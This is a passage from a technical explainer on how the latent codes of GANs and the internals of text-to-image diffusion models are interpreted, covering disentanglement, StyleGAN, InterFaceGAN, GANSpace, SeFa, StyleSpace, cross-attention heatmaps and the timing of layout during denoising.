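where p_data(x) is how common a picture is among real photographs and p_g(x) is how common it is among generated ones. An output of 0.8 means that the picture is four times as common among the photographs. This is useful for comparing the two populations, but it doesn't explain why a particular picture looks the way it does.

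A picture can get a low output without having a flaw. Suppose 30% of the church photographs show a door, and a generator draws perfect churches but never a door. Doorless churches make up 70% of the photographs and 100% of the generated pictures, so the best discriminator gives each of them 0.7 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.41. Examining one of these generated pictures would reveal no flaw to explain why it scored below 0.5.

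If the generator matches the photographs perfectly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every picture, which carries no information. Real GANs may never reach this point. The proof that training converges assumes that training adjusts the two functions directly. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the proof does not apply to deep networks, where training adjusts weights instead. The output of a real discriminator is therefore only a rough guide to the ratio.

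### Why a single number need not mean anything

Suppose a generator draws grey rectangles from a code of two numbers, z1 and z2, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In generator A, z1 sets the brightness and z2 sets the width. Generator B uses the same code differently:

brightness = (z1 + z2)/√2

width = (z2 − z1)/√2

The two results are again independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each combination of brightness and width is therefore as likely from one generator as from the other. Any discriminator gives both generators the same average score, so V is the same for both, and the objective does not favor either one.

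In generator A, raising z1 by 1 makes the rectangle brighter by 1 and doesn't change its width. In generator B, it makes the rectangle brighter by 0.71 and narrower by 0.71. Generator B's control for brightness is a direction that combines z1 and z2. Raising both by 0.71 makes the rectangle brighter by 1 without changing its width. Someone who changed one number at a time would wrongly conclude that generator B had no control for brightness.

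Researchers call a code disentangled if each number controls one property, and entangled if the numbers mix properties, as in generator B. A code of 512 numbers can be rotated in infinitely many ways, and only a few of these rotations would line the properties up with single numbers. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the individual numbers of a normally distributed code as no better than random directions.

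The problem goes beyond rotations. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that any code of two or more independent continuous numbers can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new number depends on every old one, yet the new code has exactly the same distribution. A second generator can take the scrambled code, undo the scrambling internally, and make the same population of images. So if a method that uses only images finds a code that is perfectly disentangled for one generator, that code is completely entangled for the other.

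A rotation is enough to scramble normally distributed numbers. If the numbers are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the possible codes form a square, and a square turned by 45 degrees no longer covers the same region, so the scrambling function has to be nonlinear. Changing only the brightness could then mean following a curve through the codes, with no single direction that would work everywhere.

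Locatello and colleagues' proof shows that disentanglement needs further assumptions about both the model and the data, such as a network design that favours some codes over others. They don't conclude that it is hopeless in practice. They also used six methods to train more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which learn to compress images into short codes and rebuild them, on seven image datasets. Because these models aren't GANs, the numbers don't apply directly to GANs. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels. Their longer paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

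### StyleGAN's intermediate space

Some GAN designs make directions easier to find. The best known is StyleGAN, introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018). Its mapping network of eight fully connected layers first turns the code z into another list of 512 numbers, w. Researchers call the space of original codes Z and the space of the new ones W.

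The image itself starts from a learned grid of 4 by 4 positions that is the same for every picture. At each layer, StyleGAN computes a scale and a shift for every feature map from w. It first brings the map x to mean 0 and variance 1, then applies them:

new map = scale × (x − mean) / standard deviation + shift

The next layer does the same with its own scales and shifts, so each set controls only one convolution. A user can therefore use one picture's w for some layers and another picture's w for the rest. For faces, the layers at 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 positions set the pose, face shape and eyeglasses. The layers from 64 by 64 upwards mostly set colours and fine texture.

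StyleGAN also adds fresh noise at every layer, so the code no longer determines every detail of the picture. The noise changes details such as where individual hairs lie, but not the pose or the person's identity.

Karras and colleagues explain why W is needed with an example in which the training photographs contain no long-haired men. If z1 set masculinity and z2 set hair length, both would be above average in a quarter of all codes. Many of these codes would produce long-haired men, which the discriminator could easily recognise as generated. The generator therefore has to fill that region of Z with other people, which makes the relation between code and picture less linear. W does not have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can leave the region for long-haired men almost empty and make the relation more linear elsewhere.

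### Measuring entanglement by path length

To test this, Karras and colleagues move from one code to another in a straight line and measure how much the picture changes along the way. If a beard appears halfway between two beardless faces, the path is longer than it needs to be. In W, the perceptual path length is

l_W = E[(1/ε²) × d(g(w_t), g(w_{t+ε}))]

where w_t is the point a fraction t of the way from one code to the other, g is the part of the generator that draws the picture, and ε is 0.0001. The distance d compares the activations of the two pictures in VGG-16, weighted to match people's judgements of similarity. The average E covers 100,000 random samples.

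They also fitted a flat boundary through the codes for each of 40 properties, such as male or female, and measured how much uncertainty about the property remained once they knew which side of the boundary a code was on. Lower scores are better on both measures, and the best possible score on this one, called separability, is 1.

| Generator, trained on faces | Space | Path length | Separability score |
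|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Traditional with mapping network | Z | 896.2 | 170.29 |
| Traditional with mapping network | W | 324.5 | 6.52 |
| StyleGAN without mapping network | Z | 283.5 | 9.88 |
| StyleGAN with mapping network | W | 234.0 | 3.79 |

The mapping network helps in both designs but accounts for only part of StyleGAN's shorter path. A version with styles and a mapping network but no added noise had a path length of 446.2 in W, longer than the traditional generator's. Adding noise reduced it to 200.5. I suspect that without the noise, small details such as hairs had to come from w, so they shifted whenever w changed.

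Path length measures how smoothly the picture changes along straight lines, so a short path doesn't show that individual numbers in the code have a meaning. Generators A and B have exactly the same path length, because rotating the codes changes neither the distances between them nor how often they occur. Someone still has to find out which lines correspond to which properties.

### Directions from labelled pictures

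Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, find directions with the help of a classifier. Their method works like this:

1. Generate 500,000 faces from random codes.
2. Have a classifier score each face for a property, such as smiling.
3. Keep the 10,000 codes with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
4. Use 70% of these to fit a flat boundary, the 512-dimensional equivalent of a plane, that separates the two groups.
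5. Take the direction n at right angles to the boundary, and edit a face by changing its code from z to z + αn.

On a Progressive GAN, the boundaries for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses each classified more than 95% of the held-out codes correctly. These codes were all clear cases because the method had discarded the middle of the range. Accuracy on the remaining 480,000 codes was above 75%, and some of the errors may come from the classifier, which is less reliable on ambiguous faces.

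The boundary alone shows only a correlation between codes and scores. A stronger test is to move a code across the boundary and check that only the property changes in the picture. This mostly works near the boundary, but far from it the face turns into a different person. Random codes hardly ever lie that far out, since fewer than one in a million is more than 5 units from a given boundary.

Often a second property changes too. Making a face older in the Progressive GAN also tended to make it more masculine. If n1 is the direction for age and n2 the direction for gender, both of length 1, Shen and colleagues edit along

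n1 − (n1·n2) n2

which removes the part of n1 that points along n2. For example, let n1 be (0.8, 0.6) and n2 be (0, 1). Their product n1·n2 is 0.6, so the new direction is (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0). A step along n1 would have moved the code 0.6 units towards "male", but a step along the new direction doesn't move it that way at all. It also moves the code less far towards "old", by 0.64 instead of 1, so the user has to take a larger step.

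This correction depends on the boundaries being accurate. In StyleGAN's W space, the directions for age and eyeglasses were already almost at right angles, so the projection changed very little, and making a face look older could still add glasses.

### Directions without labels

A classifier can only find properties it was trained to recognise. GANSpace instead finds the directions in which StyleGAN's codes vary most. It draws a million random codes, computes w for each, and applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the results. PCA finds the direction with the largest variance, then the direction with the largest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. PCA would be useless in Z, where the variance is the same in every direction. For BigGAN, which has no W, GANSpace applies PCA to the activations of the first linear layer, then uses regression to find matching directions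 in the code.

In StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, the first 100 of 512 components account for 85% of the variance for faces. In every model Härkönen and colleagues examined, large changes of viewpoint and layout came only from the first 20 or so. In pictures of cats, fixing the first eight components and randomising the other 504 kept the pose roughly the same but changed the cat and the background. Doing the reverse changed the pose and kept the appearance. Using eight random directions in place of the first eight components did not separate pose from appearance in this way.

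A component can still mix properties. One of the first components for faces turned the head and also changed the apparent gender. Applying it only to the first three layers turned the head with much less change to other properties. Users found many edits by trying components and ranges of layers with sliders and naming the changes they saw.

Härkönen and colleagues compared their edits with those of earlier methods only by eye. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) measured the edits and found that they could be highly entangled. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, did better than PCA. ICA can't recover a rotation of normally distributed numbers, as generators A and B show, but the distribution of w is not exactly normal.

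*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) introduces SeFa, which finds directions for changing the code and needs no labels or sample pictures. It uses the first step that the generator applies to the code z, y = Az + b, where A is a table of learned weights and b is a constant. Moving the code a distance α in direction n changes y by αAn, whatever the original code was. If An is zero, the picture cannot change, so SeFa finds the directions n of length 1 that make An as long as possible. These are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues (the directions that AᵀA stretches most without turning), and computing them takes less than a second.

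SeFa can undo the rotation in generator B if one property has more influence than the other. Suppose the first step computes 3(z1 + z2)/√2 for brightness and (z2 − z1)/√2 for width. Then AᵀA is the table with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 9, and (−0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 1, which are the directions for brightness and width. Without the factor of 3, AᵀA would stretch every direction equally, and SeFa could not identify these two. SeFa therefore assumes that important properties have large weights.

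*OptGAN* (2022) argues that SeFa does approximately the same calculation as GANSpace, but on the generator's weights instead of a sample of codes. Shen and Zhou applied both methods to a StyleGAN trained on faces and asked people which one changed a chosen property better. People modestly preferred SeFa, choosing it in 59% of cases and GANSpace in 41%.

Shen and Zhou also asked ten people to judge the directions SeFa found in five generators. In the later layers, people probably found a meaning in 15 of the 36 directions that had an obvious effect on street scenes, and in 48 of the 50 that had one on churches. The paper's caption labels the two numbers the other way round, but then more directions would have a meaning than had any obvious effect.

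A comparison with InterFaceGAN shows what labels add. For each direction, Shen and Zhou edited 2,000 faces from a Progressive GAN and scored the results with a classifier. The numbers are average changes in score, and a higher gender score means "male".

| Property edited | Method | Its own score | Gender score | Age score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | InterFaceGAN | 0.53 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| Pose | SeFa | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
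| Eyeglasses | InterFaceGAN | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Eyeglasses | SeFa | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

Both methods turn the head cleanly, but neither has a clean direction for eyeglasses. Even InterFaceGAN's eyeglasses direction, before any projection, changes the gender score more than the eyeglasses score. SeFa's results for eyeglasses are identical to its results for gender, so it apparently found no separate direction for glasses. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses change too little of the picture to produce a large eigenvalue, so a small object can have little effect on the first layer even if it matters a great deal to the user.

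### Single style channels

In StyleGAN2, each feature map has a single style parameter that sets its strength. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) treats these parameters as a space of their own, S. For images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, S has 9,088 parameters, of which 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 on the steps that turn the maps into colours.

The comparison of the spaces used 500,000 generated faces, scored by 40 classifiers, and kept the 31 properties that were common enough. Each space then received two scores, both with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement measures how far each number in the space relates to only one property, and completeness measures how far each property depends on only one number.

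| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Single numbers in S often have a meaning. Wu and colleagues point out that a number in W affects all the feature maps of a layer, while a number in S affects only one. The layer's nonlinearity probably matters too, because it acts on each feature map separately, so a rotation that mixed the maps would generally change the pictures. This is the kind of assumption about the model that Locatello and colleagues proved necessary.

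Wu and colleagues also looked for style channels that affect only one part of the picture. For each channel, they computed which pixels in 1,000 pictures would change most if its style parameter changed, and compared these pixels with the regions marked by a segmentation network. They kept the channels that mostly affected the same kind of region. In the face generator, they kept 1,871 of the 6,048 channels, mostly for clothes and hair. Four channels for the ear gave separate control over whether it was visible, its shape and whether it had an earring. These channels are closely related to the units that draw trees or doors in a Progressive GAN, but a style parameter sets the strength of a whole feature map rather than at one spot.

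To find the channel for a property such as grey hair, the user collects 10 to 30 example pictures. The program compares each channel's average value in the examples with its average over all generated pictures, and ranks the channels by how strongly and consistently they differ. InterFaceGAN, by comparison, needs about 20,000 labelled pictures for each property. Wu and colleagues report that editing single channels also changes other properties less than editing in W does.

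### What directions inherit from the data

A GAN learns which properties go together in its training photographs, and the directions reflect these correlations. For the Progressive GAN, gender, age and eyeglasses were correlated to a similar degree in the training photographs, the generated faces and the directions. Smiling and gender were uncorrelated in those photographs but correlated in the ones used to train StyleGAN. So a direction for "smile" represents smiling as it occurs in one collection of photographs, along with any properties correlated with it there.

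Härkönen and colleagues report that making a car sportier also puts it on an open road, while making it more of a family car puts it in woods or a city street, much as in advertisements. Turning a dog often opens its mouth. Some combinations are impossible to reach. For example, an edit that adds wrinkles to adults has almost no effect on a child, and one that adds make-up to women does little to men. The same edit can therefore have different effects on different pictures, even though it adds the same numbers to each picture's code.

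People also decide what a direction is called. The GANSpace user who named a car direction "sporty" could just as reasonably have called it "open road". InterFaceGAN takes its names from a classifier, which can be wrong or have learned the same correlations as the GAN. For StyleSpace, Wu and colleagues judged for themselves which channels had a meaning. Of the 10 most localised channels for each region, they found that 4 to 10 did. A direction supports a claim such as "this change to the code adds glasses", which anyone can test by editing more pictures. A test of whether it adds *only* glasses will miss any other change that the tester doesn't think to measure.

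### Finding a code for a real photograph

A photograph from a camera has no latent code, so to edit it with a GAN, the user first has to find a code from which the generator reproduces it. Researchers call this inversion. One way is to start from some code w and adjust it step by step to minimize the difference between the generator's output, G(w), and the photograph. Another is to train a second network, an encoder, to predict the code from the photograph. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the encoder took less than a tenth of a second per photograph, while step-by-step adjustment took about three minutes but preserved the person's identity better.

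A GAN may be unable to match a real picture exactly, because it doesn't learn the full variety of real pictures. Users can get closer by using a different w for each layer. In an 18-layer StyleGAN, this gives them 9,216 numbers to adjust instead of 512, but it also allows combinations that the generator never used in training. When Wu and colleagues gave each layer an unrelated w, the faces looked somewhat less natural.

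In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) added path length, previously used as a measurement, to StyleGAN2's training objective. This made the generator much easier to invert, enough that they could reliably tell whether a particular network had made a picture.

The code is a cause of a generated picture because the generator made the picture from it. The code that inversion finds for a photograph explains only the generator's copy of that photograph. If an earring in the photograph is missing from the copy, changing the code along any direction cannot show what the earring depended on.

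### After diffusion models

InterFaceGAN, GANSpace, SeFa and StyleSpace all date from 2020, before diffusion models replaced GANs in most image generation, but Palaev and colleagues were still improving on GANSpace in 2023. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey of GANs trained on small image collections, describes GANSpace as a way to control the generated images and make them more varied.

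Designers need these directions less now, because someone who wants a face with glasses can usually ask for one in a prompt. Researchers still use the idea that a direction can represent a property. In diffusion models, they mostly look for such directions in the network's activations, because these models have no short code like w that controls the whole picture in a single pass.

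## How a diffusion model turns a prompt into an image

In a text-to-image diffusion model, the picture depends on the words of a prompt, on random starting noise, and on a network that runs dozens of times. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, divide Stable Diffusion into three networks: a text encoder, a denoising network called a U-Net, and an autoencoder that compresses images and restores them. The prompt "a church on a hill" passes through them like this:

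1. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adds a marker at the start and another at the end. It turns each token into a list of numbers.
2. A random number generator fills a small grid with noise. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the grid has 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each.
3. The U-Net estimates the noise in the grid, using the encoded prompt and the number of the current step. A fixed formula, the sampler, removes part of it. The program repeats this, 30 times in Tang and colleagues' experiments.
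4. The decoder half of the autoencoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

The U-Net therefore works on 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432 colour values. It shrinks the grid in stages to 8 by 8 positions, called the bottleneck, and then enlarges it again. Skip connections copy activations from the first half straight to the second, so fine detail doesn't have to pass through the bottleneck. Cross-attention layers bring in the encoded words at several stages.

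At every step, the unfinished image x is a mixture:

x = √a × clean image + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a rises from almost 0 at the first step to 1 at the end. Once the network has estimated the noise, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the clean image. The sampler mixes this estimate with slightly less noise than before and passes the result to the next step. The first estimates are poor. When a is 0.01, the rearranged formula divides by √0.01 = 0.1, so an error of 0.1 in the noise estimate becomes an error of about 1 in the clean image.

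### Guidance

With the prompt as an ordinary input, pictures tend to follow it only loosely. Most systems therefore run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerate the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The number s is the guidance scale. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) uses 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the network estimates the noise at one position as 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it, the guided estimate is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50, far above both.

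Thirty steps with guidance take 60 evaluations of the U-Net, and the 50 steps that Yeung and colleagues use take 100.

Guidance also changes how much an activation matters. With s at 7.5, the guided estimate equals 7.5 times the estimate with the prompt minus 6.5 times the one without. A feature that raises both estimates by 0.01 raises the result by 0.01, but a feature that raises only the estimate with the prompt by 0.01 raises the result by 0.075. Someone who measures a feature's effect in a single pass could therefore misjudge its effect on the picture.

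### Why repetition makes the model harder to explain

The same weights do different things at different steps. In *eDiff-I*, Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022) describe how a network relies mainly on the text when the image is mostly noise and mainly on the image later on. They suspected that one set of weights could not do both well, so they made several copies of a trained network and specialised each for a range of noise levels. This made the images match their prompts better. Most models still use one set of weights throughout, so a label for a unit may hold only at certain steps. When Yeung and colleagues compared the bottleneck's activations across 50 steps, the first 10 to 15 steps resembled one another, and a much longer block of similar steps followed.

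A word's effect on the image also depends on the noise. If the prompt includes "church", the church's position and shape vary with the noise, so the word does not add a fixed pattern. Tang and colleagues considered measuring each word's influence by changing the input slightly, but in pilot experiments even minor changes produced significantly different images.

Finally, early choices constrain later ones. Imagine a picture that consists of a single number, −1 for a church with its door on the left and +1 for a church with its door on the right, where both are equally common. With a perfect network and very small steps, a starting value of 0.5 develops like this:

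| a | Unfinished image x | Estimate of the clean image | Push needed to reach the other side (in standard deviations of the remaining noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 2.7 |

Any positive starting value ends at +1 and any negative one at −1, so the starting noise determines the door's position. But the first estimate of the clean image is 0.05, very close to halfway between the two churches, and a viewer would see nothing in it. Moving the door takes only a small push at this stage but a large one near the end.

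### When layout, objects and detail are settled

Researchers have tested how early in the generation process they can predict a property of the finished image, and how late they can still change it. These two points can differ, as in the door example.

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, predicted where the objects in 5,000 prompts would appear, using only activations inside Stable Diffusion 1.4. They decomposed the activations with sparse autoencoders and matched the resulting features to objects. At the first step, when the model's estimate of the finished image showed nothing recognisable, the predicted regions already overlapped the real ones with an average intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.26. This is a rough prediction, since marking the whole picture as the object scored about 0.2 in a different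 test by Tang and colleagues. Accuracy rose until about halfway through generation and then levelled off. In one picture of a church, the region for "church" still included the doors and windows at the halfway point but left them out at the last step, perhaps because more specific features represented them by then.

Newer models seem to settle the layout early too. Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, estimated the clean image at every step and scored how well it matched the prompt. The score rose steeply at first, then flattened after about 11% of the process in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. By then, the estimated images already showed the main layout. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) examines activations in Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5 and finds that the layout and large objects become stable after 20% to 30% of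 the process.

In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) explain this order by comparing photographs with noise. The broad shapes in a photograph are much stronger than its fine texture, while random noise is about equally strong at every scale. Increasing noise therefore obscures the texture first and the shapes last, so a network that reverses the process can recover the shapes first.

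Researchers switch the prompt partway through to find out what can still change. Balaji and colleagues started with a prompt about a lemur with cards and switched to one about a lion with honey. Using the second prompt for only the last 7% of the steps did not visibly change the picture. Using it for the last 30% replaced the lemur and the cards with the lion and the honey, though the first prompt's influence remained visible. Using it for the last 60% overrode the first prompt.

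*Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) uses the same trick to draw a wolf and a bat at midday. The prompt starts with "dog" and "bird" and later switches to "wolf" and "bat", which changes the animals but keeps the daylight. Starting with "rat" instead of "bird" fails because rats don't fly. The early layout then has no flying animal, and the result is a sitting wolf with bat wings.

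These results suggest that a model can replace an object long after it has fixed the layout, as long as the new object fits where the old one was. The percentages are hard to compare between studies because samplers remove noise at different rates and the prompt switches are single examples.

Tinaz and colleagues edited the model's activations directly. They moved an object by adding its features in one quarter of the bottleneck's grid and subtracting them elsewhere. They changed the style by adding a feature such as "cartoon" across the whole grid.

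| Stage of the intervention | Object in the chosen quarter (chance 25%) | Picture closer to the chosen style | Change to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

The last column shows the perceptual difference made by the style edits. Early edits mostly rearranged the scene without giving it the style. Late edits changed only small details of texture, but they often counted as successes because any increase in similarity to the style was enough.

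One weakness of the layout test is that its interventions differed in strength, with settings of 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 late. A stronger intervention in the middle might have moved more objects, but a setting of 400 already distorted the pictures, so a higher one would probably have damaged them further. In one case, an attempt to move a book to the top left turned a teacup there into a book.

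Yi and colleagues also used the timing to reduce computation by 25% or more. They removed the pass with the prompt from the later steps, and the images barely changed. Each step normally has two passes, so removing one from about half the steps should save about a quarter of the computation.

### Linking words to regions with cross-attention

A cross-attention layer compares the image's activations at each position with every token of the prompt, and gives each token a weight. The weights at one position add up to 1:

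weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q holds numbers computed from the image, K holds numbers computed from the tokens, and d is the length of each list. The softmax function turns the comparisons into positive weights. The layer then multiplies the values V, a second set of numbers computed from the tokens, by these weights and adds up the results.

Tang and colleagues' method, DAAM, turns the weights into a heatmap for each word. It takes the word's weights from every cross-attention layer, every attention head (one of several parallel comparisons within a layer) and every step, enlarges them to the size of the picture, and adds them up. To get a sharp region, a user can keep only the positions whose total is at least, say, 40% of the highest.

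To test the heatmaps, Tang and colleagues outlined the objects in 200 generated pictures by hand. Half of the prompts were realistic, and the others had their nouns swapped at random. On the realistic prompts, DAAM averaged an IoU of 64.8% for 80 common categories and 60.7% for all nouns. Mask2Former, a network trained to segment these 80 categories, averaged 84.0% for them and 32.5% for all nouns. DAAM did only slightly worse on the scrambled prompts.

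When people rated the heatmaps, those for nouns, verbs and adjectives averaged about "good", and those for numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair". It is hard to say which pixels should represent "two", so a low rating may be partly due to an unclear question rather than a poor heatmap.

The heatmaps gave some insight into errors. When a prompt asked for "a giraffe and a zebra", the model often drew only one of the animals, and the heatmaps of such similar nouns overlapped more than those of less similar nouns. Heatmaps for adjectives spread far beyond the noun, and Tang and colleagues confirmed this wide effect with an experiment. When they held the layout fixed and changed only the adjective, the whole picture changed.

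*Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) revises DAAM, which treats all attention heads equally. It measures which heads respond most to a visual concept and uses that measurement to choose which maps to combine.

### ConceptAttention in diffusion transformers

Newer models such as Flux replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which processes patches of the image and tokens of the prompt together. In many of its layers, each patch and token can use information from all the others, so the numbers representing the prompt change from layer to layer. A heatmap of the raw attention weights can be made only for words in the prompt, and adding a word would change the image.

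Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, get around this by adding words that can read the picture but not affect it. The user chooses some concepts, such as "church", "sky" and "grass". The program encodes them and sends them through the layers with the same weights that process the prompt. At each layer, the concepts draw on the image patches and on one another, while the patches and the prompt ignore the concepts. The program then compares the layer's output for each patch with its output for each concept:

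score = softmax(patch output · concept output)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. Averaging the scores over several layers gives one heatmap per concept.

Helbling and colleagues tested the heatmaps on real photographs. They encoded each photograph, added noise, and ran the network on the result. The scores are average IoUs in percent:

| Method | Model | ImageNet photographs | Pascal VOC, one kind of object | Pascal VOC, several kinds |
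|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Raw attention weights | Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the two rows for Flux, because DAAM ran on a different model. Using the layers' outputs instead of the attention weights improved the score in all three tests, most clearly in photographs with several kinds of object. When Helbling and colleagues stopped information from the image from reaching the concepts, the ImageNet score fell to about 35. Heatmaps were best with a medium amount of noise, probably because the network has little noise to remove from a nearly clean image.

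### Why attention need not show a cause

A good segmentation score shows that a heatmap is in the right place, but not that the word caused the object to appear there. ConceptAttention prevents its concept words from influencing the image, so they cannot be the cause. The heatmap for "church" is useful for showing where the network's activations resemble that concept, but it doesn't explain why the image contains a church.

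Similarly, a large raw attention weight doesn't guarantee a large influence on the image, because a token's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value. A weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.01 contributes 0.009, while a weight of 0.05 on a value of 2 contributes 0.1. Yi and colleagues found that the marker at the start of the prompt receives more than 0.9 of the attention on average, even though it carries no information about the words. The text encoder reads from left to right, so the marker's numbers are the same for every prompt.

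The end marker causes a different problem. Because it comes last, its numbers can summarise the whole prompt. Yi and colleagues swapped the end markers of pairs of prompts such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair". The pictures mostly showed the object from the prompt that had supplied the marker, although some information from the other words remained. This counts against reading DAAM's map for "bird" as the full influence of that word, because some of the information about the bird reaches the picture through the end marker, which has its own map. Yi and colleagues did not intend their experiment as a criticism of attention heatmaps.

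Causal evidence also supports cross-attention. Balaji and colleagues built a tool that lets a user select a word of the prompt and paint the region where it should apply. The tool raises the word's attention weights in that region, and the object tends to appear there. Changing the weights can therefore control an object's position, but we can't tell from a heatmap alone whether the weights did so in a picture made without the tool. To find out, a researcher would have to change them and generate the picture again from the same noise.

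### Changing the words and measuring the picture

An outsider without access to attention weights can still change the prompt. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, a master's thesis, applies this to models that edit a photograph according to a written instruction, such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing". The program creates several dozen variants of the instruction and runs the model on each. It measures how far every result is from the original one, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement that turns one distribution of numbers into another. It then fits a weighted sum:

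predicted change = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + …

Here z₁ is 1 if the variant keeps the first word and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for the other words. Variants close to the original instruction count more in the fit. The size of each θ shows how important its word is, and the program displays these sizes as a heatmap over the sentence. In Dehghani's example, variants with "snowing" produced snow and those without it did not.

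Unlike an attention heatmap, this measures the effect of an actual change to the input. It also suits editing a photograph better than generating a new image, since the photograph keeps most of the scene fixed. A new picture of a church could change in many ways when a word is removed, as Tang and colleagues' pilot experiments suggest. In either case, the user should keep the starting noise the same, or the sum will include differences caused by the noise as if the words had caused them.

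A weighted sum also can't represent words that can substitute for each other, like the two edges in the four-pixel network. If either "snow" or "winter" is enough to produce snow, the fit splits the credit between them and hides that each word matters only when the other is missing. Even a good fit shows which words mattered, but not how the network used them.

### Directions in the bottleneck

Researchers wanted to edit properties that no single word controls, so they looked for directions like those in a GAN's latent space. They found them in the U-Net's bottleneck, and they call its activations h-space. In Stable Diffusion, h-space has 8 by 8 positions with 1,280 channels each, or 81,920 numbers. According to Tinaz and colleagues, both Kwon and colleagues and Haas and colleagues edited pictures by changing these activations.

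Park and colleagues found directions by computing how small changes to the unfinished image affect the bottleneck and choosing the changes with the largest effect. SeFa does a similar calculation for GANs, but it analyses one fixed table of weights. A U-Net's response to small changes depends on the current image and step, so a direction found for one image may not work for another.

A direction in h-space gives less control over the image than one in StyleGAN's W space. Tinaz and colleagues had to intervene strongly at the bottleneck. They say this is likely because skip connections carry information around it, and because guidance mixes in the output of the pass without the prompt, where they had not intervened. Diffusion transformers have no such bottleneck, so researchers add directions to the activations after a chosen layer instead. For example, *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues,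 2026) adds one sparse-autoencoder feature within a selected region and keeps the prompt and noise fixed, so any change in the image must come from the feature.

### Which layers hold a style or an object

A researcher can test what a layer contributes by giving it a different prompt than the other layers get. If only that layer gets a description of a watercolour and the picture becomes a watercolour, the layer can control style.

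*Disentangled Stylized Image Generation via IP-Cross-Attention Rearrangement* (2026) does this with a reference picture in place of words, feeding it into some of the cross-attention blocks at some of the steps. In the first 300 of 1,000 time steps, the reference mainly affects layout and colour. In the middle it affects content and style, and in the last 300 it affects texture and fine detail. In some blocks, the reference imposes its layout, and in the deep blocks it influences the picture so much that the picture stops following the text. The paper gets the most style with the least unwanted content by using shallow and intermediate blocks in the middle time steps.

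These causal results show where a style can enter the model, but not necessarily where the model stores it. A block might pass on a watercolour style supplied from outside without producing one itself when the prompt says "watercolour". To test that, a researcher would have to remove the word's influence from one block at a time and see whether the style disappears. Tinaz and colleagues could predict a picture's layout from all three blocks they examined, and did not see strong specialisation between them.

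### Autoregressive and hybrid generators

These findings come from diffusion models, most of them several years old. Yu and Lu found that layout also forms early in two of the strongest open models. Tinaz and colleagues expect features like those in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to appear in transformers too, because they think the features come more from the training task than from the network's design. Whether the findings apply to autoregressive and hybrid generators depends largely on how the model builds its picture, which companies such as OpenAI and Google don't disclose for their leading systems.

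In an autoregressive generator that works from the top of the picture to the bottom, early choices would also constrain later ones. But it would finish the sky in full detail before starting on the church, so the sequence of layout, objects and texture would not apply. If a hybrid first produces a rough version piece by piece and then refines it by diffusion, the layout may be settled before the first denoising step. Guidance and h-space can be used only in systems that contain the parts they act on.

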